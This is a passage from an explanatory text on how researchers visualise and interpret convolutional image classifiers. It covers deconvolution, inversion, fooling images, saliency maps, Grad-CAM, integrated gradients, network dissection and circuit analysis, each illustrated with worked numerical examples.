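5. It applies the transposed filters, which means that it multiplies each remaining value by every weight in the filter and adds the products to the patch below. For a value of 30 and a filter whose rows read -1, 0, 1, each row of the patch becomes -30, 0, 30. This is a picture of an edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right.
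6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until it reaches the pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolutional network's calculation differs from computing a gradient only at the rectification step. Suppose a value of -4 is passed back to a unit that was active when the network processed the photograph. The gradient calculation keeps the -4, while the deconvolutional network replaces it with zero. If a value of 4 is passed back to an inactive unit, the gradient calculation discards it and the deconvolutional network keeps it. A deconvolutional picture therefore does not show exactly how the activation would change if the pixels changed.

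The switches also affect what people see. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out that the method copies the positions from the photograph instead of working them out from the activation. Some of the crisp outline of a dog's face in such a picture therefore comes from the original photograph. Zeiler and Fergus themselves had written that this is why each projection resembles a small piece of the original image.

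### What the pictures showed, and the repair they prompted

Zeiler and Fergus picked units at random from each layer. For each unit, they found the nine strongest activations among ImageNet's validation photographs, which they had not used in training, and projected each activation back to the pixels.

| Layer | What the units responded to |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
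| 3 | Textures such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | Parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

The descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of the pictures, but they fit the usual expectation that later layers detect larger and more complex things. The network was trained only on photographs and labels for whole objects, with no labels for parts such as birds' legs.

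One unit in the fifth layer shows why the projections can be more useful than the photographs alone. The nine patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common, but the projections left out the foreground objects and showed the grass behind them. Unlike in Pomerleau's case, a picture revealed a grass detector before anything had gone wrong. However, the picture doesn't show what later layers did with this information. They may have relied on it heavily to recognise cows, for example, or given it almost no weight.

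Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve the design that had won the 2012 contest. Its first-layer filters detected very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second-layer pictures contained false patterns, which they traced to the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves between positions. The stride was 4, so the filter skipped three out of every four positions in each direction. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The top-5 error of a single network on the validation photographs fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, which is 800 fewer mistakes in 50,000 images.

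This is good evidence that looking inside can help a designer, but the new network also had denser connections in its middle layers, which may account for some of the improvement. The problem with the first layer was visible in the filters themselves, so only the second-layer diagnosis needed the new method. Zeiler and Fergus also lowered the error again, to 16.0%, through ordinary trial and error, by making three of the layers wider.

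### Rebuilding an image from a layer's output

Vedaldi and his Oxford colleague Aravindh Mahendran studied whole layers instead of single units. They asked how much of a photograph one could recover from the numbers that a layer outputs for it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and change the image until the layer's output for it, $\Phi(x)$, comes close to its output for the photograph, $\Phi_0$. In simplified form, the program minimises

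$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural. Their main penalty, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the version they used most, which squares the differences, a row of pixels that reads 0, 10, 0, 10 costs 300, and a row that reads 0, 0, 10, 10 costs only 100. The program therefore prefers smooth patches to speckle.

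The program could recover the photograph almost exactly from the first few layers. The images from later convolutional layers were still faithful but increasingly fuzzy. The images from the fully connected layers contained rearranged parts of the original, so a photograph of a flamingo became several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the network ends up with "just a sketch" of the object, which is evidently enough to classify it. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the reconstruction and recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Some of that information presumably lies in the small probabilities of the wrong labels. Their method is faster, but Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that a network trained this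 way may produce an average of the many images that fit the representation.

Inversion reconstructs an image from whatever information a layer has kept, including details that later layers may ignore. It therefore can't show which part of a mammogram a network has taken as a marker of cancer, although Scientific American compared it to asking a network that question. Inversion is better at showing what a layer has discarded. If two images that look different to a person produce the same output at that layer, later layers can't distinguish them.

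Weakening the smoothness penalty brought the network's output for the rebuilt image closer to its output for the photograph, but made the image unrecognisable to people. For the last layer, the two outputs differed by 5.3% on average with the weakest penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi tried, and by 8.5% with one 100 times as heavy. They chose the heavier penalty because much lighter ones gave images that barely resembled anything natural.

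### Confident answers to meaningless images

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran into the same problem while hoping to produce recognisable pictures. Their 2014 paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, describes a program that evolves images. It alters an image at random, shows it to a copy of the 2012 winner, and keeps it if the network assigns some class a higher probability than it did for any earlier image. One version of the program altered individual pixels, and the other altered a formula that draws patterns with symmetry and repetition.

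With patterns, the median probability across the 1,000 classes reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about as high as for real photographs. Many images scored at least 99.99% although they were unrecognisable as their class. Altering single pixels worked less well, with a median of 22% after 20,000 rounds, but for 45 classes it still produced images that looked like television static and scored 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated Simonyan's method and reached 99.99% with images that were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made these images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the probability.

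People who knew the label of a patterned image could often see where it came from. The image for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to training the network to tell 1,000 classes apart, which means that an image needs only the features that distinguish its class from the other 999. Removing some of the repeated elements from an image often lowered the network's probability for the class a little, which suggests that the network was adding up local details whether or not they formed one plausible object.

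The network also has no class for "none of these", as Mahendran and Vedaldi note, and its probabilities must add up to 100%. This explains why it gives some label to static, but not why it gives one label 99% when it could give every class 0.1%. When Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images and retrained the network, its median confidence for new patterned images fell from 88% to 12%. But 15 rounds of retraining made no difference on a smaller network that read handwritten digits.

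These images often work on more than one network. Nguyen and colleagues gave images bred on one ImageNet network to another with the same design but different starting weights. The second network gave the same label 64% of the time, far more often than chance, although both networks gave a probability of 99% or more to only about 6% of the images. This suggests that many of the images contain something that separately trained networks both learn to detect. They may even show what is enough to produce a label more accurately than a lifelike picture would, though people can't learn much from an image of static.

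### Making the pictures readable

The obvious remedy was to restrict the search to images that people can read. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, call the speckle and extreme pixel values in unrestricted images "hacks". They alternated two steps. The first changes the image to raise the activation, as before, and the second makes the image slightly more natural. For the second step they combined four operations:

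- shrinking all pixel values a little, so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate
- blurring the image, which removes fine speckle
- setting the faintest pixels to zero, so that the background stays empty
- setting to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation.

Someone must choose the strength of each operation. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations, looked at the results and kept four that complemented each other. They reported that a person could nearly always guess the class from a set of the resulting images, but this is less impressive because they had chosen the settings to produce recognisable images. Later experiments tested the separate question of whether such pictures help people predict what a network will do.

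They also wrote a program that displays every activation while a person moves about in front of a webcam, which gave better evidence than the pictures alone. One fifth-layer unit responded to faces, including those of a cat and a lion, in different positions and lighting. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network must have learned to detect them because they help with other labels. Another unit responded most strongly to dogs' faces but also to flowers on a blanket. The nine photographs that activated it most contained no flowers, so someone who looked only at those would have missed its response to flowers.

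In *Inceptionism*, the Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a well-known variation on the method to generate images of classes such as "banana" from noise. They found that this worked well only if they required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells all had a muscular arm attached. The engineers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. This is probably the clearest example of a picture exposing a possible shortcut. A developer who saw these images would know to test the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, though the images don't prove that it would fail on them.

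They then started from ordinary photographs and used the program to strengthen whatever a chosen layer had already detected. The program maximises the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. Raising an activation from 10 to 11 adds 21 to that sum, while raising one from 1 to 2 adds only 3, so the strongest activations grow fastest. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it more like a bird, which raises the activation further. After many rounds, a detailed bird appears in the sky. The network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so it detected animals nearly everywhere. Google released the code as DeepDream. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) reports that DeepDream grew into a small art movement while the research behind it continued.

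### What comes from the network and what comes from the researcher

The research led to much clearer pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, shifted, rotated and resized the image slightly at random before each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. They also changed how the program represents colour and fine detail, which made speckle less likely to form. They place all the methods on a scale from no constraint to real photographs. Every position on it has a cost:

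| Constraint on the image | Typical result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Noise and fine repeating patterns | People cannot read it |
| Smoothing or blurring | Softer shapes | Removes real edges along with the noise |
| Random shifts and rotations | Clean, sharp shapes | Hides responses that a small shift would destroy |
| A second network that has learned to draw realistic images | Nearly photographic pictures | Some of the content may come from the second network |
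| Real photographs only | Photographs | Includes things that merely accompany the feature |

A researcher who wants readable pictures therefore has to supply some idea of what a natural image looks like, and may then mistake that idea for something the network has learned. The problem is worst when a second network generates the images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2016 method in which a generator network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and a program searches for the list whose image most activates the unit. Images made for "bell pepper" without a generator tend to show scattered pieces of pepper, while those made with one show objects that look whole. The generator may have supplied the shape, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny green skin.

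Yosinski and colleagues reasonably reply that milder constraints, such as blurring, can't explain all the structure in their images. Some of their beetle images had structure spanning more than 100 pixels. Blurring only makes nearby pixels alike, so the arrangement of distant parts into a beetle must have come from the network. They conclude that a network trained to recognise jaguars may have learned something about the four legs as well as the spots. This argument doesn't work for a generator that has already learned what animals look like.

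A picture can be accurate and still mislead by showing only part of what a unit detects. Olah and colleagues made an image for one unit that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then generated several images for the unit at once, using a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. They checked this against real photographs, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The photographs tested a hypothesis that came from the synthetic images, so the two together are more convincing than either alone.

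Some units are harder to describe. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the first filters in each layer, whereas they said Yosinski and colleagues had picked ones that were easy to interpret. Many of the patterns from the middle and later layers suggested objects or parts of objects, but it was hard to give them a clear meaning. Olah and colleagues found one unit that responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. They took this as a sign that single units may be the wrong things to study, and wrote that feature visualisation by itself would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The pictures for that unit show what raises its activation, but not how the later layers distinguish cars from cats.

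## Heatmaps of the pixels behind a single decision

Feature visualisation may show that a unit detects dogs' faces in general, but a doctor looking at a scan wants to know which part of it led the network to classify it as "tumour". Several methods are designed to show this with a heatmap, or saliency map, in which brighter pixels have a greater estimated influence on that one decision.

A network can detect one thing in a photograph and base its answer on another. In one photograph that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to the text on a car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. In another, the most active map responded to faces, but the answer depended on a dog. Even an accurate picture of what those feature maps respond to would have pointed to the wrong part of the photograph.

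### Covering part of the image

Zeiler and Fergus discovered this with a method called occlusion. The program covers part of the photograph with a grey square, runs the network and records the probability of the correct class. It then moves the square and repeats the process until it has covered every part of the photograph. A map of the recorded probabilities shows where the square lowered the probability most.

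They wanted to know whether the network identified an object from the object itself or from its surroundings. One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the most probable label was still "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". So the network had relied on the face to recognise the dog.

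Occlusion is an experiment on the network that covers one area of the image with grey and measures how much the probability falls. Its result is easy to state, and it needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it is slow. Moving a 50-pixel square in steps of 10 pixels over a 224 by 224 pixel image takes 324 runs of the network.

The result also depends on what the program replaces the missing pixels with. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a plain square may add a feature as well as hide one. In their experiments, the colour of the square affected which areas seemed important. Some researchers fill the square with random pixel values instead, which makes this less likely.

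A different problem arises when the image contains more evidence than the network needs. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label, covering one of them hardly changes the probability. The heatmap would show both dogs as unimportant, although covering both would change the answer.

### The gradient as a heatmap

Simonyan and colleagues replaced these hundreds of runs with a single calculation. They started from the simple case where the class score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, such as $3a - b$ for two pixels $a$ and $b$. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Changing $a$ moves the score three times as far as changing $b$ by the same amount.

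A real network's score is not a fixed weighted sum, but for very small changes to a particular photograph $I_0$ it behaves almost like one:

$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $w$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The program gets all of it by working backwards through the network once. Each pixel has three entries in $w$, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues drop the minus signs and keep the largest of the three:

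$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ its colour. If the three entries are 0.2, -0.7 and 0.1, the heatmap shows 0.7. Taking absolute values makes sense if the aim is to find pixels that affect the score in either direction. It also means that a bright pixel may be one that would raise the score if it became lighter or one that would lower it.

The bright areas often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although their network had learned only from image labels. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from marked object locations. They extended the bright areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour because the heatmap might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

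However, a gradient describes how the score would change if the pixels changed, not what produced the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph in which yellow flowers hide part of a rooster. A gradient map may highlight the flowers even though they aren't evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would restore the hidden part of the bird and probably raise the score.

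Occlusion and gradients can disagree without either being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one specific direction. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) instead searches for regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction, and reports that gradient maps for photographs of scenes looked close to random. This is a reason not to use gradients to find such regions, though they may still correctly measure the effect of that tiny change.

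### Three ways back through a rectified unit

The deconvolutional network, which projects an activation back to the pixels, can also produce a picture for one decision. So can guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced for a network without max pooling. Without max pooling, there are no switches to guide the projection, and the deconvolutional network failed to produce sharp pictures from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation therefore changes the rule for passing a signal back through rectification. This rule is the only difference between the three methods when they are applied to the same network and treat pooling the same way.

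Suppose four units received the inputs in the top row when the network processed the photograph, and the layer above now sends the signals in the second row back to them.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input before rectification | 2 | -1 | 3 | -2 |
| Signal coming back | -1 | 4 | 5 | -2 |
| Gradient passes on | -1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network passes on | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
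| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The gradient method passes a signal back through a unit if the unit's input was positive, and the deconvolutional network does so if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive, so it passes back only the 5.

Guided backpropagation gives by far the sharpest pictures of the three, but it does so by discarding information. Unit 1 was active, and a stronger activation there would have lowered the score. Guided backpropagation drops this negative influence, which the gradient keeps. Springenberg and colleagues themselves say that guided backpropagation, like the deconvolutional network, does not compute a true gradient.

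The sharpness can also hide a more serious weakness, which is that the picture may hardly depend on the label. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied guided backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The picture for "tiger cat" was almost the same as the picture for "boxer", the dog's breed. Such a picture does little to explain why the network chose one label over the other.

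### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues built on a method that does distinguish between classes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, redesigned the end of the network so that its last feature maps led almost directly to the answer. Their network averages each of these maps to a single number, and the class score is a weighted sum of the averages. Because averaging and adding can happen in either order, the program can also add up the weighted maps first:

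$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at one position, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that unit for class $c$. The result is the class activation map. Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. One has a 1 at top left, the other has a 2 at bottom right, and all the other cells are zero. If the weights are 0.5 and -1, the class activation map is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

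The average of its four cells is -0.375, which is exactly the class score. No other heatmap described so far divides up the score in this way. The highlighted areas also change with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was brightest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat part below. In photographs of activities, the maps highlighted the toothbrush for "brushing teeth" and the chainsaw for "cutting trees".

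To get this exactness, developers have to remove the fully connected layers and retrain the network. Zhou and colleagues found that this usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The 2012 winner lost the most accuracy. Its top-5 error on the validation photographs rose from 19.5% to 26.3%, although adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 20.9%.

Grad-CAM avoids the redesign by using gradients in place of the weights. The program computes how much the class score $y^c$ would change with each activation in a feature map $A^k$, and averages these gradients over the map's $Z$ positions to get a weight for the whole map:

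$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The rest is the same as before, except for a final rectification. If the averaged gradients in the example are again 0.5 and -1, the -2 at bottom right becomes zero and the heatmap has a single bright cell, 0.5 at top left. Selvaraju and colleagues added this step to show only the evidence for a class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

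Grad-CAM works on almost any convolutional network, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it alongside gradient maps. But Grad-CAM loses the exact relation to the score in two places.

Rectification hides the evidence against the class. In the example, the heatmap shows one patch of support, although the hidden cell counts against the class four times as strongly as that patch counts for it. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, imperceptibly to people, until a network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the animals, though the network gave both labels almost no chance. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust. It also shows that a convincing map for a class doesn't mean the network gives that class a high probability, and neither map explains why the answer was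 "airliner". Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map of the evidence against a class, which developers could show next to the usual one.

Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. Suppose the weight of 0.5 is the average of 0, 0, 0 and 2, with the 2 at bottom right. A slightly stronger activation at top left would then have no effect on the score, yet top left is the only cell that Grad-CAM highlights. This can't happen in the network Zhou and colleagues designed, because every position in a feature map has the same gradient there.

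Both methods produce coarse maps. The last layer typically has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, and the program stretches the map to fit the photograph. The activation in a cell also depends on pixels well outside its block, so the edges of a bright area aren't exact.

Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the picture from guided backpropagation to get finer detail. They noted that Grad-CAM alone located the cat but left it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat". The combined picture showed the stripes, ears and eyes. They then tested the pictures on 43 online workers, using photographs that contained two kinds of object. Each worker saw a picture made for one of the two and had to say which. The workers were right 61% of the time with the combined pictures and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right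 about half the time, so even the combined pictures helped only modestly.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A plain gradient can be zero for a feature that decided the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign the input no importance, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Networks often behave like this with clear photographs, where making the dog slightly clearer barely changes the score.

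Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of any evidence. They usually chose a black one. The program changes the baseline into the photograph by small steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the total change in that pixel:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

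where $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from one to the other. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the total change of 2 gives a credit of 1, the full change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the credits always add up to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

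The heatmap depends on the baseline, the image that the original is compared with. A pixel that has the same value in both images gets no credit, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. In an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), the black parts of a killer whale stay dark in the heatmap when the baseline is black. The paper explains that any other single colour would have the same fault for objects of that colour. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids this but favours fine detail, since blurring hardly changes a smooth area. Random noise may match some pixels by chance, so the program has to average over many noisy baselines. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) say that constant, averaged and blurred baselines introduce assumptions about colour, texture or fine detail that don't match how the model behaves. They propose computing a separate baseline for each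 image instead.

Even with an agreed baseline, credit can be divided in more than one way. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it stays the smaller one as both inputs rise in proportion from the baseline. Another method changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. The output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed, so whichever changes last gets the credit, and each input ends up with half. In both methods, the credit adds up to the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients partly because it treats interchangeable inputs alike with far less computation, but they concede that choosing between the two answers here is somewhat subjective.

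Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They want researchers who publish a heatmap to state what they compared the image with, how they altered the image and what rule they used to divide the credit among its pixels. This seems reasonable, because two people with different heatmaps of the same scan may otherwise think they disagree about the network when they have only asked different questions about it.

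### A location is not a reason

Even a perfect heatmap shows only which part of the image a decision depended on. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* gives an example in which saliency maps give no idea why a network would label the same picture as a dog or as a musical instrument. Rudin objects that knowing where a network "is looking" does not tell anyone what it does with that part of the image.

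*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a heatmap for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap is brightest on the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It could look the same whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both. One way to find out would be to recolour the stripe without altering its outline. If the score fell sharply, colour mattered.

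Achtibat and colleagues looked for the answer inside the network. Their method starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels. To make a heatmap for a single unit, they keep only the shares that pass through it. They then collect the photographs in which that unit contributed most to the score. For the flicker, they found units they named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dotted texture, mostly on the bird's body, contributed more than anything on the head. They acknowledge that the names are their subjective reading of the photographs, so this answer has the same weakness as feature visualisation.

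They also examined a network that estimates people's ages. For three faces, the heatmaps all highlighted the area around the eyes, but the network gave three different age groups. They interpreted the units as showing that the network had relied on large irises and round eyes for a child, on the visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for a young adult, and largely on heavy wrinkles for someone over 60.

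Knowing where the important pixels are can still help researchers find a fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate in a further test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers suspected that the network was using gender. The maps might have looked much the same if the network had been detecting surgical caps. But when the researchers checked the search results, they found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They put more female doctors and male nurses into the training set without making it larger, and the retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test. The heatmaps suggested where to look for the fault, but most of the evidence for it came from the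 count and the retraining.

A heatmap's usefulness to a doctor depends on what the doctor can recognise in the highlighted area. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and the heatmap highlighted a few small spots that appeared to be lesions. An eye specialist can check whether lesions like these justify the grade. In Vedaldi's mammogram example, a heatmap could show the woman's doctor which tissue had raised her predicted risk, but if that tissue looked healthy, the doctor would still not know what the network had detected in it.

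## Reconstructing how units and connections produce an answer

Some researchers think that pictures and heatmaps don't explain enough. A picture may suggest that a unit detects wheels, and a heatmap may show that a decision depended on the wheels, but neither shows how the network gets from detecting wheels to answering "car". That information is in the weights between the units. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) compares a network to a program in which variables such as "is_curve", "is_wheel" and "is_car" have no definitions yet. To fill them in, people must first work out what each unit detects and then what the weights between units do. The order matters because a person can understand a weight only after learning what the units it connects detect. For example, a positive weight is easy to understand once it is known to run from a wheel detector to a car detector.

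### Matching units to named concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the first step. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and keeps the areas above that level. It then compares these areas with the pixels marked for each concept:

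$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in either area}}$$

The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap is above 0.04. Suppose that a unit's areas and the pixels marked "lamp" each come to 1,000 pixels, of which 250 are shared. The overlap is 250 divided by the 1,750 pixels in either area, or 0.14. Since 77 shared pixels would be enough to pass, a unit could count as a lamp detector with over 90% of its strongest responses outside the lamps. The threshold is still well above chance, because two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the images would have an overlap of about 0.0025.

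Bau and colleagues had online workers check the labels for a network with the 2012 winner's design, which the researchers had trained to classify scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) also reports the kinds of concept that people found.

| Convolutional layer | Units that people could describe | Most common kind | Automatic labels that people accepted |
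|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | Colour (36) | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | Texture (53) | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | Object (109) | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | Object (127) | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | Object (114) | 71% |

The last column covers only the units that people could describe, so in the fifth layer the automatic label suited about 138 of all 256 units, or 54%. Some labels failed because the program's list of concepts didn't include what the unit detects.

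The choice of test images matters too. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a chest X-ray network with a unit labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to a hospital's markings on the image. They prove limits on how far the measured match between a unit and a concept can be from the true match. These limits are loosest for rare concepts, which few test images contain. They propose repeating the labelling on random resamples of the images and reporting a set of possible labels for each unit. For medical use, this seems better than reporting a single label.

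Earlier research had suggested that random mixtures of units are as easy to interpret as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation, which is reversible and so loses no information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the top layers, the network was 51.7% accurate with mixtures and 51.9% accurate with the original units. So single units are easier to name than random mixtures, but a network doesn't need nameable units to be accurate.

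### Removing the units

A unit may match a concept without affecting the answer. To test this, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, set chosen units to zero in a larger network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers measured how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes, a test on which guessing is right half the time:

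| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other classes showed the same pattern, each with its own 20 units. This is better evidence than a heatmap, because it identifies what the network detected and shows by experiment that the answer depended on it.

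However, it does not show what the network did with the snow and the houses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance (whether it affects the output) from its causal role (what it does). Removing a part can establish its relevance, but the same result may fit several accounts of its role. They also cite research in which a unit's selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one kind of image than to others, was a poor guide to its importance, so researchers have to test importance separately.

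### Three claims and a car detector

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went on to the weights. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers had designed in 2014 for ImageNet, and made three claims that they called speculative:

- Features are the basic parts of a network, and people can understand them. Each corresponds to a "direction", which is a weighted combination of the units in one layer and often just a single unit.
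- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

If the third claim is true, researchers could compile a catalogue of features and reuse it on other networks. Otherwise they would have to start again with each one. Olah and colleagues had found a couple of simple features in several network designs, but admitted that this evidence was anecdotal.

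Their simplest example of a circuit is a car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1. It draws on detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the layer before. Its weights depend on position, so windows increase its activation at the top and wheels increase it at the bottom. In a simplified version with invented weights and only two positions, one above the other, the weight for windows is 1 at the top and -1 at the bottom, and the weights for wheels are the reverse. A car with a window activation of 3 at the top and a wheel activation of 2 at the bottom gives a total of 5. If the photograph is upside down, the total is -5, which rectification changes to zero.

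A heatmap might highlight the wheels and windows without showing that their order matters. The circuit shows this and gives a prediction that someone could test with an upside-down car. Olah and colleagues consider the main advantage of circuits to be that a person who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

Another circuit detects dogs' heads. It processes left-facing and right-facing heads along separate paths, which suppress each other, and then combines the two. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent had produced this, because the network could instead have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The circuit is evidence that networks do not always just add up local details, although the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2014 had suggested that they mostly do.

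### The curve detectors

The team tested its approach most thoroughly on ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to detect curves facing in a particular direction. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these units because curve detectors lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts that networks contain, and detectors for things like ears or cars, which many doubt really exist.

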